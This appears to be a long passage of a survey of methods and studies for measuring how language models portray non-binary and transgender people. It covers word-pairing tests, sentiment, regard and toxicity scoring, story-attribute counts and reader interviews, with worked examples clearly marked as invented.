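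Other studies disagree. *Social Perception of Non-Binary Individuals* (Hansen and Żółtak, 2022) studied how Polish speakers perceive people who use non-binary verb forms. *Gender Categorization and Stereotypes Beyond the Binary* (Weißflog and Grigoryan, 2024) varied the faces, expressions and occupations of the people that participants judged. *Evaluations of Gender Non-Binary Individuals* (Garcia, Goodfriend and Cunningham, 2023) reports a smaller experiment with 127 participants. The table includes the results of the first two studies as Dörr and colleagues summarise them.

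| Study | Competence of non-binary people | Warmth of non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrow and Lopez | Lowest of seven groups | Lower than most groups |
| McCarty and Burt | Lower than men and women | Inconsistent |
| Hansen and Żółtak | Lower than men and women | Lower than men and women |
| Garcia and colleagues | Not lower than cisgender people | Not lower than cisgender people |
| Weißflog and Grigoryan | Similar to men and women | Similar to men and women |
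| Dörr and colleagues | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Garcia and colleagues' result fits poorly with the Stereotype Content Model, under which groups seen as lower in status should also be rated as less competent. Their participants gave non-binary people lower status but did not rate them as less competent.

In the largest experiment here, Dörr and colleagues showed 1,275 German adults an email from an applicant for a job as an IT consultant. Some applicants asked for gender-neutral forms of address, some for masculine or feminine ones, and others made no request. On a scale from 1 to 5, applicants with a gender-neutral request scored 4.18 for competence, compared with 4.20 for masculine requests and 4.15 for feminine ones. They scored 3.93 for warmth, compared with 4.00 for both masculine and feminine requests. Yet participants hired only 67% of them, compared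 with 77% of applicants with a masculine request and 68% of those with a feminine one.

Equal ratings for warmth and competence therefore don't guarantee equal treatment. The averages also hid a difference among participants. Those less open to the idea of non-binary genders rated the gender-neutral applicants lower in warmth and competence and hired them less often than masculine ones, while those more open hired both about equally.

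The studies' results may differ partly because of what participants knew about the person they were rating. Ostrow and Lopez asked about non-binary people as a group, as did McCarty and Burt, and both studies found lower competence ratings. Dörr and colleagues' participants read a particular person's application, which gave them other information to judge. The Polish study doesn't fit this explanation well, because its participants judged individual speakers and still rated them lower. The explanation is still worth testing on models, since a model might answer "How competent are non-binary people?" differently from "How competent is Robin, a non-binary librarian with ten years' experience?"

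### Pairing words with groups

Ostrow and Lopez had to drop negative words because the models refused to apply them to social groups. A word-pairing test avoids this problem by making the judgement less obvious. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) based theirs on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can and researchers measure which combinations slow them down. Response times don't measure associations in models as they do in people, so Bai and colleagues gave the models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each, which none of the models refused to do.

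The score uses two labels, *a* and *b*, and two lists containing equal numbers of words. List X_a holds the words that fit the stereotype of *a*, and list X_b those that fit the stereotype of *b*. If N(a, X_a) is the number of words from X_a that the model gives to *a*, then

score = N(a, X_a) / [N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)] + N(b, X_b) / [N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)] − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. Suppose a researcher uses the labels "non-binary person" and "man" with five negative and five positive words, and treats the negative words as the stereotype of non-binary people. The model's answers are as follows.

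| Label | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary person | 3 | 1 |
| Man | 2 | 4 |

The score is 3/4 + 4/6 − 1, or about 0.42. This equals the share of the non-binary person's words that are negative (75%) minus the share of the man's words that are negative (33%). A positive score here is unfavourable to non-binary people, so the valence difference is −0.42.

Because the formula uses shares, a preference for one label doesn't by itself affect the score. If the model gave the non-binary person four negative and four positive words and the man one of each, the score would be 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. But if it gave every word to one label, the formula would divide by zero for the other, and the researcher would need a separate rule for that case.

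The size of the score needs more caution. The model has to choose a label for every word, so "awful" goes wholly to one group even if the model only slightly prefers that label. A weak but consistent preference can therefore produce a score of 1 (see the later section on forced choices).

Bai and colleagues tested eight models available in early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes from research on people, and found bias on 19. GPT-4's results were striking because it had done well on ordinary tests of bias. On one set of questions that didn't give enough information for an answer, it correctly replied 98% of the time that it couldn't tell. Yet in one word-pairing trial it gave all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black".

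The gender tests covered only men and women. The models linked women with home and the humanities, and men with careers and science. But these tests measure stereotypes about roles, not which gender the model describes more favourably. In the sexual orientation tests, the models tended to give gay people the more positive words. That result is a good reason not to assume that a word-pairing test would link non-binary people with more negative words just because they are a minority.

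Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-4's pairings correlated with its decisions in related scenarios. When the score was one unit higher, such as 1 rather than 0, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 did the two tasks one after the other in the same prompt, so its pairings could have influenced its decisions directly. The scenarios also closely matched the word lists, so the link may be weaker for decisions that have less in common with the test.

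### A test of "transgender" and "cisgender"

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) adapted the word-pairing test to the labels "transgender" and "cisgender". The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The words belonged to eight categories, including emotions, morality, appearance and knowledge, each with 15 positive and 15 negative words. The researchers drew them from a list of prejudices compiled in consultation with transgender people. For each category, they gave the models five positive and five negative words and repeated this 50 times with new selections.

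Hirsch and colleagues asked the models whether it was appropriate to attribute good traits to cisgender people and bad ones to transgender people, and the answer was no. But in the word-pairing test, most scores in both languages showed that the models linked the traits to the groups in this way. The bias was most consistent for appearance, risk and veracity (whether someone is honest or genuine).

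Some of these words may reflect what happens to transgender people more than what they are supposedly like. The negative words for risk include "harassment", "assault" and "suicide". A model could link these with "transgender" because it has learned from articles about violence against transgender people, and the test would count this the same as a belief that they are dangerous. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores context. This explanation is less plausible for words such as "ugliness" and "deceitful".

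The study by Hirsch and colleagues had no non-binary category, and its result for transgender people can't be assumed to apply to non-binary people. The Williams Institute estimates that most transgender adults in the United States are men or women. McCarty and Burt's participants thought non-binary people were more competent than transgender men and women, but thought their identities were less valid. A model could plausibly give non-binary people better or worse scores than it gives transgender people. The comparison with "cisgender" also doesn't give separate results for men and for women.

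A direct test would pair the same words with "non-binary person" and "man", then with "non-binary person" and "woman". Repeating it with "cisgender man" and "cisgender woman" would be the usual way to check whether specialised vocabulary affects the results. The researcher would also need to replace words that mainly describe hostility from others, or report the results for those words separately.

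Hirsch and colleagues also had the models choose which of two patients, one transgender and one cisgender, should get a medical appointment. Despite the negative word pairings, the choices didn't consistently disadvantage transgender patients. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured them for HIV testing and mental health care, while most of the models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, which could delay care for transgender men who need it. Both patterns follow stereotypes about what each group needs, and a single score from positive and negative words could not have predicted them.

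### Physical attributes and low association

Ratings can also measure how strongly people link a feature with a gender, rather than whether they think the feature is good or bad. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (September 2026), Wan, Lin and Kreiss collected 316 descriptions such as "a chiseled jawline" and "an hourglass figure". They asked 304 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone was to use each description for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Each participant rated a given description for only one gender, so they couldn't compare the three directly.

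The human participants' ratings averaged 4.50 for women, 4.29 for men and 3.98 for non-binary people, so they associated the attributes least with non-binary people. This doesn't mean that they found non-binary people unattractive. If participants rate "radiant skin" 5 for women and 4 for non-binary people, and "greasy hair" 4 for women and 3 for non-binary people, the non-binary average is a whole point lower. But the gap between the flattering and unflattering attributes is the same for both groups, so there is no difference in valence between them. For "greasy hair" alone, the weaker association is more favourable to non-binary people.

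Wan and colleagues suggest that people may have less of a shared idea of what a non-binary person looks like. The ratings fit this explanation, since participants agreed least about non-binary people. The list may also contribute, because familiar physical descriptions are likely to include many that people associate with conventional ideas of men and women.

Wan and colleagues then asked 16 models the same question. The models partly reproduced the human pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, with an average correlation of 0.67 between its ratings and the human averages. Most models kept to the middle of the scale, from 3 to 5, and used 6 and 7 less often than people did.

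Some models also avoided the question, most often for non-binary people. One model replied that non-binary people can have any eye shape, like anyone else. Almost all such replies came from Gemini 3 Flash and instruction-tuned open models, while the base versions of those open models rarely gave them. This suggests that instruction tuning was responsible.

In some of these replies, the model objected to the question but still answered "1", the lowest rating. A program that collects only the numbers would record these replies as very weak associations. If a model rated 80 attributes at 4 for non-binary people and objected to another 20 but answered 1, its average would be 3.4, compared with 4 if the objections were excluded.

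## Scoring the tone of completed sentences

A researcher can also have a model complete sentences such as "The non-binary neighbour is ___" and use a second program, the scorer, to score the tone of each completion numerically. This works for thousands of sentences, without asking the model questions about a group. But the scorer can have biases of its own, and these can affect the results.

### Three scores for one sentence

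Sentiment scores measure general tone. VADER, a widely used scorer, relies on a list of words that people rated from −4 (most negative) to +4 (most positive). It adds up the ratings of the words in a text, adjusts for features such as negation, and converts the total S into a number between −1 and 1:

sentiment = S / √(S² + 15)

By itself, "kill" scores −0.69 and "loving" scores 0.60. A word that isn't on the list scores 0.

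*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019) introduced regard scores, which measure respect for the person described. A classifier estimates the probabilities that a sentence shows negative, neutral and positive regard, and subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a single number.

Researchers have usually scored toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is, so 0.8 doesn't mean twice as toxic as 0.4.

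Suppose a model writes "The non-binary neighbour is lucky that anyone still talks to them" and "The male neighbour is tired after work". The invented scores below assume a rating of +2 for "lucky", −2 for "tired" and no rating for the other words.

| Score | Non-binary neighbour | Male neighbour | Valence difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2/√19 = 0.46 | −2/√19 = −0.46 | +0.92 |
| Regard (positive − negative) | 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 | −0.75 |
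| 1 − toxicity | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 | −0.08 |

The sentiment score strongly favours the non-binary neighbour because of the word "lucky". The regard score reflects the implied insult, and the toxicity score hardly changes because the sentence contains no rude words. In principle, regard comes closest to measuring whether models describe non-binary people negatively, because a sentence can call a man tired without disrespecting him. But it is hard to find out why a regard classifier gave a particular score, whereas anyone can look up VADER's word ratings.

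### A test with 3,100 prompts

Sosto and colleagues used all three scores in QueerGen, whose vocabulary comparison is covered in the section on choosing words. They combined ten subjects, such as "neighbor" and "employee", with ten sentence templates to make 100 prompts, such as "The neighbor is seen as a". The subjects in these prompts were unmarked, meaning that the sentence doesn't state their gender or sexuality. Adding each of 30 identity labels to each prompt gave another 3,000. The researchers classed twenty of the labels as queer and the other ten, such as "cisgender man" and "straight", as not queer.

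Fourteen models each supplied one word per prompt. Four were masked models from the BERT and RoBERTa families. Six were open autoregressive models (Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1). The other four were closed, available only through their developers' services (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each). The newest models date from early 2025.

VADER scored only the added word, because the rest of the sentence can distort the result. "The neighbor likes to gossip" scores 0.27 as a whole because of "likes", while "gossip" alone scores −0.18. The other two tools scored the whole sentence with the identity label hidden. For toxicity, Sosto and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks and threats. This average can understate a serious problem. For example, a sentence that scores 0.90 as a threat and 0.05 on each of the other four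 measures averages 0.22.

The table shows which group got the least favourable scores.

| Models | Lowest sentiment | Most negative regard | Highest toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 masked | Queer labels in all 4 | Queer labels in 3 | Queer labels in 3 |
| 6 open autoregressive | Queer labels in 4, unmarked in 2 | Mostly the non-queer labels | Mixed, with small differences |
| 4 closed autoregressive | Queer labels only in GPT-4o | Queer labels in the 2 larger models | Mostly unmarked subjects |

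Masked models were the least favourable to people with queer labels. The closed models' sentiment scores differed less across the three groups, and GPT-4o Mini gave queer labels the highest sentiment. The closed models were often more toxic about unmarked subjects, which Sosto and colleagues suggest may be due to safety training. Such training may teach a model to be careful around identity words but not when it describes someone without an identity label.

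The toxicity result is weaker than it looks, because the paper found no statistically significant difference between the three groups in GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The difference was significant in GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and all four masked models, although BERT-base showed no significant difference in sentiment.

Although the closed models had balanced sentiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the most negative regard for people with queer labels, and these differences were among the largest in the study. One possible reason is a change in word choice that VADER can't detect. In five of the models, including both versions of Gemini, the most frequent word for people with queer labels was "person", while for unmarked subjects the same models most often wrote "teacher", "doctor", "musician" or "leader". "Teacher" has a sentiment score of 0, so replacing it with "person" leaves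 the average unchanged. But the regard classifier gave "The classmate has earned a living as a teacher" a 0.96 probability of positive regard, so the same replacement could lower the regard score.

VADER also classed about 93% of the models' words as neutral, with 3.5% negative and 3.7% positive. Each model wrote only 100 words for unmarked subjects, so on average about seven of them determined the group's sentiment score. A small gap between two groups can therefore come from a few words.

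### The results for non-binary labels

Only five of the 20 queer labels name a non-binary identity, so the main results can't be treated as results about non-binary people.

Sosto and colleagues chart an average for each label but don't print the figures. They report negative sentiment for labels containing "gender", such as "agender" and "genderfluid". That should include "genderqueer" and "bigender", but their discussion doesn't name either, and it gives no result for "nonbinary".

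Labels containing "sexual" scored high for identity attacks, including "heterosexual" as well as "homosexual" and "asexual". Labels for women, including "lesbian" and "cisgender woman", tended to score higher for toxicity than their male counterparts. The high toxicity for queer labels therefore comes partly from labels unrelated to being non-binary. The averages by label also pool all 14 models, although the masked and closed models behaved differently.

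QueerGen is therefore evidence that older masked models write less favourably about a broad group that includes non-binary people. It doesn't give the difference in valence between non-binary people and men or women. The prompts and code are public, so a researcher could rerun the test and compare valence for "nonbinary" with valence for "cisgender man" and "cisgender woman" in each model.

### One completion or five

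The main test used only each model's top completion. Chat models usually draw each word at random from several likely ones, so Sosto and colleagues repeated the test with five completions per prompt. They used 100 prompts for unmarked subjects, 100 for randomly chosen queer labels and 100 for randomly chosen non-queer ones.

Sentiment and regard scores became slightly flatter. Masked models moved closer to neutral or positive sentiment, and the closed models became more positive about people with queer labels. In masked models, toxicity fell by about 0.02 for every group, so the gaps between groups stayed the same. Sosto and colleagues warn that looking only at the top completion may overstate bias, but conclude that their main patterns generally held.

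Some of the flattening could come from the method. Suppose a masked model gives "fool" (sentiment −0.44) a probability of 0.60 and four neutral words a combined probability of 0.10. The top completion scores −0.44, while a plain average of all five scores −0.09. Weighting the five words by probability gives "fool" 86% of the weight and an average of −0.38. For the autoregressive models, the researchers ran each prompt five times but also switched from always picking the likeliest word to the model's normal setting, so the comparison changes two things at once.

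The follow-up is also too small to show whether the top completion exaggerates bias against non-binary people in particular, because 25 of its 300 prompts are expected to be about non-binary people.

### An index without a direction

Shan and colleagues scored longer texts in their Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index. They took 200 sentence openings from the web that began with "he" or "she" and didn't mention names, jobs, nationalities or gendered words such as "husband". They wrote a version of each opening for each of eleven pronoun sets (*he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns). Twenty-two models, from GPT-2 to Claude 4 Sonnet, continued the resulting 2,200 prompts with up to 200 tokens. The researchers ran most of the tests in 2024 and the last in May 2025.

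For each opening, the researchers measured how far the eleven sentiment scores lay from their average. They subtracted the mean distance from 1 to get a "sentiment neutrality" score, and calculated a "non-toxicity" score the same way from Perspective's ratings. Across the 22 models, sentiment neutrality ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 and non-toxicity from 0.81 to 0.96. The table gives some examples and a check that used VADER instead of the main sentiment classifier.

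| Model | Sentiment neutrality | The same with VADER | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Yi-1.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Neither score shows which group the model described more negatively, as the first section explained for sentiment. The name "non-toxicity" is also misleading, because a model that wrote equally toxic texts about everyone would score a perfect 1.

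Chance also lowers the scores. The models ran at a setting that makes their texts vary a lot, so eleven continuations of the same opening would differ in sentiment even if all of them used *he*. Shan and colleagues didn't subtract this variation. Claude 4's score of 0.83 means an average distance of 0.17, but an unknown part of that distance comes from chance rather than pronouns. Running each opening eleven times with a single pronoun would show how much.

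The choice of scorer also affects how the models rank. The two sets of sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.785, which Shan and colleagues consider strong agreement, but changing to VADER moved Qwen 3 from 10th place to 19th and DeepSeek V3 from 21st to 11th.

The researchers also read individual continuations and found no consistent direction, with some more positive for binary pronouns and others for neopronouns. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed a sentence about someone who "was shocked that the police officer's notes". With *he*, the notes were "so detailed and accurate". With the neopronoun *co*, they gave a "skewed and inaccurate picture". The second version is more negative, but the negative tone is about the notes, not the person who read them. Such cases are common when long texts are scored for sentiment.

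The same data could answer the question about direction. If s(n, xe) is the sentiment of the continuation of opening *n* with *xe*, the valence difference from *he* is the average over all N openings:

(1/N) × Σ [s(n, xe) − s(n, he)]

Chance differences tend to cancel out in this average, but they always add up in the index. The result would still be about a pronoun rather than non-binary people as such. Models also often switch to another pronoun partway through, so some of the text scored under *xe* would be about a "he" or "she".

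### When the scorer creates the difference

A scorer that reacts to identity words can produce a gap between groups even when the model treats them alike. Jigsaw found this problem in early evaluations of its Perspective classifier, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The classifier rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. If a model wrote "teacher" for every person in a test, a scorer like this could still rate the sentences about some of them as more toxic.

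Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied the harder case of slurs that members of the targeted group use without hostility. They made 109 templates from posts by Twitter users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and inserted different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary people then judged whether each post was harmful. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author did not.

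Dorn and colleagues compared these judgements with ratings from two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three chat models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. Among posts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, annotators judged only 8% of those flagged by Perspective and 4% of those flagged by Detoxify to be harmful. These figures are low partly because very few of the posts were harmful. The researchers had also chosen posts that Detoxify rated as highly toxic, which makes Detoxify look worse than it would on ordinary posts.

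Perspective and Detoxify also each failed to flag more than half of the harmful posts written by outsiders. A biased scorer can therefore make a model look hostile to non-binary people, or it can miss real hostility.

The chat models did better with more information. When the researchers told Llama 2 who the author was and gave it worked examples, the share of the group members' posts it flagged that were harmful rose from 19% to 40%. All three chat models are now old, and newer ones may judge such posts better. The study also concerns slurs in human posts, not labels such as "non-binary" in test sentences. It shows that these scorers relied heavily on particular words, but it can't be used to correct the toxicity scores in QueerGen or the index.

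### What hiding the label fixes

Sosto and colleagues hid the identity label from the scorers so that the label itself couldn't affect the scores. They gave the regard classifier "the xyz individual" instead of "the genderqueer individual".

Hiding the identity label doesn't help when the model's completion reveals the identity. DeepSeek R1 completed "The genderqueer individual often behaves like a" with "androgynous", a word for someone who looks neither clearly masculine nor clearly feminine. VADER scored it 0 and Perspective flagged nothing, but the regard classifier gave the sentence a 0.95 probability of negative regard, even with the label hidden. The classifier may have reacted to the topic of gender or to the odd grammar of "behaves like a androgynous". The same problem affects more of RoBERTa-large's sentences, because its most frequent completion for both labelled groups was "lesbian".

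Hiding the label can also remove information that the scorer needs. "The non-binary neighbour is seen as a man" describes someone whom others misgender, while "The xyz neighbour is seen as a man" sounds neutral. In longer texts, pronouns and details of the story also reveal the person's gender, so hiding the label does little to conceal it.

A researcher can measure the gap in scores that the scorer itself creates by giving it identical completions for every label. If "The non-binary neighbour is a teacher" scores 0.10 for toxicity and "The male neighbour is a teacher" scores 0.04, the gap of 0.06 comes from the scorer, because no model wrote either sentence. Repeating this with a range of completions, some negative, shows how large the scorer's gap can be.

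### The end of Perspective

Studies that used Perspective will soon be impossible to repeat exactly. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February. A researcher starting a study in December 2026 therefore needs another scorer.

Scores were already hard to reproduce exactly, because Jigsaw updated the classifier without version numbers that researchers could cite. Hartmann and colleagues describe a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, the collection from which Shan and colleagues took their sentence openings. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A continuation of 200 tokens is usually longer than that, so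 some of the toxicity scores in the index probably don't reflect the end of the text.

None of the replacements solves all of these problems. Detoxify is open, so researchers can keep a fixed copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, may be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take their definition of harmful text from a prompt, so researchers have to publish the prompt along with the scores.

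Hartmann and colleagues recommend human ratings where possible, or open classifiers with checked and clearly identified versions. A workable plan is to score every completion with a fixed open classifier and have people, including non-binary people, rate a random sample of completions for each label. If the classifier's scores differ from the human ratings more often for "non-binary person" than for "man" or "woman", the scores can't support a claim about the model.

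## Analysing the content of stories and descriptions

A tone score reduces a text to one number, which leaves out most of what happens in a story. Suppose a chat model writes about Robin, a non-binary painter whose colleagues used the wrong pronouns for years, and who finally finds a welcoming gallery and a happy life. A sentiment scorer would probably rate the story as positive. If the model tells a similar story about every non-binary character, but writes its male characters as engineers and lawyers with ordinary problems, the tone scores may not differ between the two groups.

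Ostrow and Lopez noticed this emphasis on hardship but didn't count how often it occurred. Some harms in the community taxonomy can also be seen only across many texts.

Researchers analyse stories and descriptions in two main ways. They can count which words, topics or attributes occur more often for one group than for others, which works for hundreds of thousands of texts. They can also ask people to read the texts, which is slow, but readers notice condescension and other meanings that counting doesn't detect.

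### Counting attributes in 650,000 stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) used the counting method on over 650,000 stories in ten languages, written by 23 models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt gave a situation, such as playing chess or going to the hospital, and one fact about the main character, such as being non-binary or having a low income. The model had to invent the other details the prompt asked for, including the character's work, education and sexual orientation.

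Three smaller language models then read each story and picked the character's attributes from a fixed list. The researchers recorded the majority answer, or "unknown" if there was no majority. In 30 stories they checked by hand, the recorded gender was always right, but the recorded professional field contradicted the human reading 13% of the time.

The researchers looked for associations in two steps, separately for each model. The first step tested whether an attribute, such as the character's job, depends on the gender in the prompt at all. Fisher's exact test estimates how often chance alone would produce differences this large. They also required a minimum value of Cramér's V, which measures the strength of a relationship from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For three genders the minimum was 0.3/√2, or about 0.21.

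The second step looks for the particular pairs behind the relationship, such as "non-binary" and "arts". The researchers kept a pair if it was statistically significant and its lift was at least 2:

lift = P(attribute | gender) / P(attribute)

This is the ratio that Ostrow and Lopez calculated for single words, applied here to facts about the character. The figures below are invented.

| Gender in the prompt | Stories | Characters working in the arts | Share | Lift |
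|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Woman | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Non-binary | 100 | 60 | 60% | 2.4 |
| All | 300 | 75 | 25% | 1 |

Non-binary characters work in the arts 2.4 times as often as characters overall, but 12 times as often as men. The first ratio, lift, understates the gap with men because the overall share includes the non-binary characters themselves. With three groups of equal size, lift can't exceed 3, even if no man or woman works in the arts. Lift also doesn't show how common an attribute is, since shares of 6% and 2.5% give the same lift as 60% and 25%.

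### Artists in all 23 models

All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries disproportionately often. The table lists this and four other associations, with the lifts and average harm ratings that Le Jeune and colleagues published alongside the preprint. In the last two rows, the prompt didn't mention gender and the model made the character non-binary.

| Fact in the prompt | What the models added | Models | Lift | Average harm rating (1 to 5) |
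|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Non-binary | Bisexual | 10 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Non-binary | Student | 3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Politically progressive | Non-binary | 10 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Works in the arts | Non-binary | 4 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

The harm ratings came from 247 people in the United Kingdom, who said how far they agreed that each association reinforces a harmful stereotype. Le Jeune and colleagues called an association harmful if its median rating was 4 or more, as it was for all five in the table. The average can be lower than the median, as with ratings of 1, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which have a median of 4 but an average of 3.2.

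Only about eight people rated each association, so it could have crossed the threshold if one or two of them had answered differently. The raters read a one-sentence description of the pattern, not the stories. The preprint describes the panel as 50.2% female and 49.8% male, which doesn't show whether any raters were non-binary.

None of these associations is simply positive or negative. Many people admire artists, and a single story about a non-binary painter does no harm. The problem is that the models repeatedly give non-binary characters the same kind of work, so fewer of them are nurses, farmers or accountants. To score this as a difference in valence, a researcher would have to decide whether being an artist is better or worse than being an accountant.

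"Bisexual" isn't an insult either. The raters also judged it harmful when models made students, adolescents or people in the arts bisexual, so they may have objected to the assumption about orientation regardless of who the character was. "Student" is an ordinary status, but repeatedly making non-binary characters students could suggest that people grow out of being non-binary. The raters believed that all three patterns for non-binary characters were common in real life, though the study didn't check this against statistics.

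The lift for bisexuality may also be partly an artefact. A value of 4.3 is possible only if fewer than a quarter of the stories compared were about non-binary characters, although the prompts divided the three genders equally. Many non-binary characters were probably left out because their orientation was "unknown". A reader can infer that a man with a wife is probably heterosexual, but can infer much less about the orientation of a non-binary person with a wife. If the extractors recorded orientation mainly when a story stated it outright, labels such as "bisexual" would be over-represented among the known cases. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that such uneven gaps can inflate lift, though they saw no sign of them in the stories they checked.

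The association with the arts is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in every model. More capable models, as ranked by people in a public chat comparison, produced slightly more harmful associations of all kinds. The models could detect the problem, since they rated associations involving gender as slightly more harmful than the human raters did. Telling them to write with "fairness and objectivity" made little difference, but telling them not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations.

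### When identity becomes the topic

A list of attributes can't capture everything a story is about. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) compared topics instead. Four open models, the newest from 2026, wrote texts about everyday situations, such as a patient seeing a doctor or an employee talking to a manager. The person in each text was queer, explicitly not queer (such as "cis man"), or simply a man, woman or person.

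The researchers used software to sort the texts into topics, then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far two groups' topics differed. It compares each group's mix of topics with the average of the two mixes. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no topics in common). If 90% of the office conversations about cisgender people concerned deadlines and 10% concerned discrimination, while those about queer people were split evenly between the two topics, the divergence would be about 0.15.

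In every setting the paper charts, the topics for queer people differed significantly from those for the other two groups. In the medical conversations, queer patients more often discussed sexual health or gender transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. The topics of recommendation letters were much more similar across the groups, which suggests that the setting matters.

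The comparison with "cis man" helps separate the effect of describing someone as queer from the effect of mentioning gender identity at all. But the queer group includes gay men, lesbians and transgender people, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference applies to non-binary people.

### How different readers judged the same stories

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues combined counting with interviews. In February 2024 they asked the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for texts about a person buying a car, going through college, applying for jobs or having unspecified experiences. They ran each prompt ten times for each of the terms "person", "man", "woman" and "non-binary person", which gave 40 texts per term.

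| Prompt | Pronouns | Mentions of "resilience" or "resilient" | Frequent difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary person | they | 21 | Misgendering (13), job applications (5) |
| Woman | she | 27 | Money (9), rejections (6) |
| Man | he | 16 | Unemployment (8), rejection emails (7) |
| Person | she in 22 texts, he in 15, none in 3 | 14 | Rejections, negotiating a deal |

All the characters had difficulties, and the word "resilience" appeared most often for women. The non-binary characters differed in how often their difficulties came from their gender. Their goals often came from it too, and many wanted to promote inclusion or express their true selves. One chose a car that reflected "their fluid identity".

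The researchers then showed a selection of the texts to 25 people in video interviews lasting about an hour. Eight were cisgender men, eight were cisgender women, and nine were non-binary or transgender. Everyone saw texts from all four wordings, including all four versions of the job application side by side.

Readers in every group noticed the focus on identity in the non-binary texts, but they disagreed about how serious a problem it was. The non-binary and transgender readers were the most critical, calling the texts condescending and stereotypical. One said the texts turned the character "into an object of struggle". Another found them inauthentic but not necessarily offensive.

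The women also criticised the focus on gender, and one said that the characters were "just non-binary, not a mythical creature". Most of the women weren't offended, and some felt unqualified to judge. Most of the men thought the texts focused too much on identity, but two saw nothing wrong and found the story realistic or even perfect.

The texts about women divided readers in a similar way. Women were uncomfortable with characters who were emotional or hesitant, whereas men tended to describe the same texts as mellow or creative. Some non-binary and transgender readers liked the lack of gendered assumptions in the neutral texts, but three were offended that the stories left out people like them.

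The study had eight or nine people in each group, so it can't establish how common these reactions are. It also doesn't separate non-binary readers from trans men and women. It does show that a researcher who asked only the men would have reported a milder problem, and the panel in *StereoTales* could have the same limitation. The texts also come from an old model, so the counts don't describe current chat models.

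### Affirming answers and medical language

Chat models also answer questions about gender, and a friendly answer can still portray people badly. The two studies below cover trans people broadly and give no separate results for non-binary people.

Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025), in *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, put questions from Quora to ChatGPT and Llama. According to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026), which gives details from a co-author, Michael Ann DeVito, most of the 825 questions expressed anti-trans sentiment. Most answers were still supportive, but about 12% were openly transphobic.

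The researchers also found outdated or subtly negative ideas in many supportive answers, which a count of hostile answers would not include. Cisgender members of the team sometimes missed problems that trans members noticed, and the trans members didn't always agree with each other.

DeVito particularly objects to answers that present every complex issue as having two sides. A model might describe the evidence for gender-affirming care and then add that the reader has a right to disagree. Whether this is a fault depends on the question, because a disputed policy can call for several viewpoints but a factual question doesn't. The team tested the models in late 2023, so the 12% figure may no longer hold.

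More recently, *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026), from the British outlet QueerAF, reported an investigation that put 168 questions to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The questions drew on a survey of QueerAF's readers and covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term. For instance, when asked why some people are transgender, all three models referred to biological factors.

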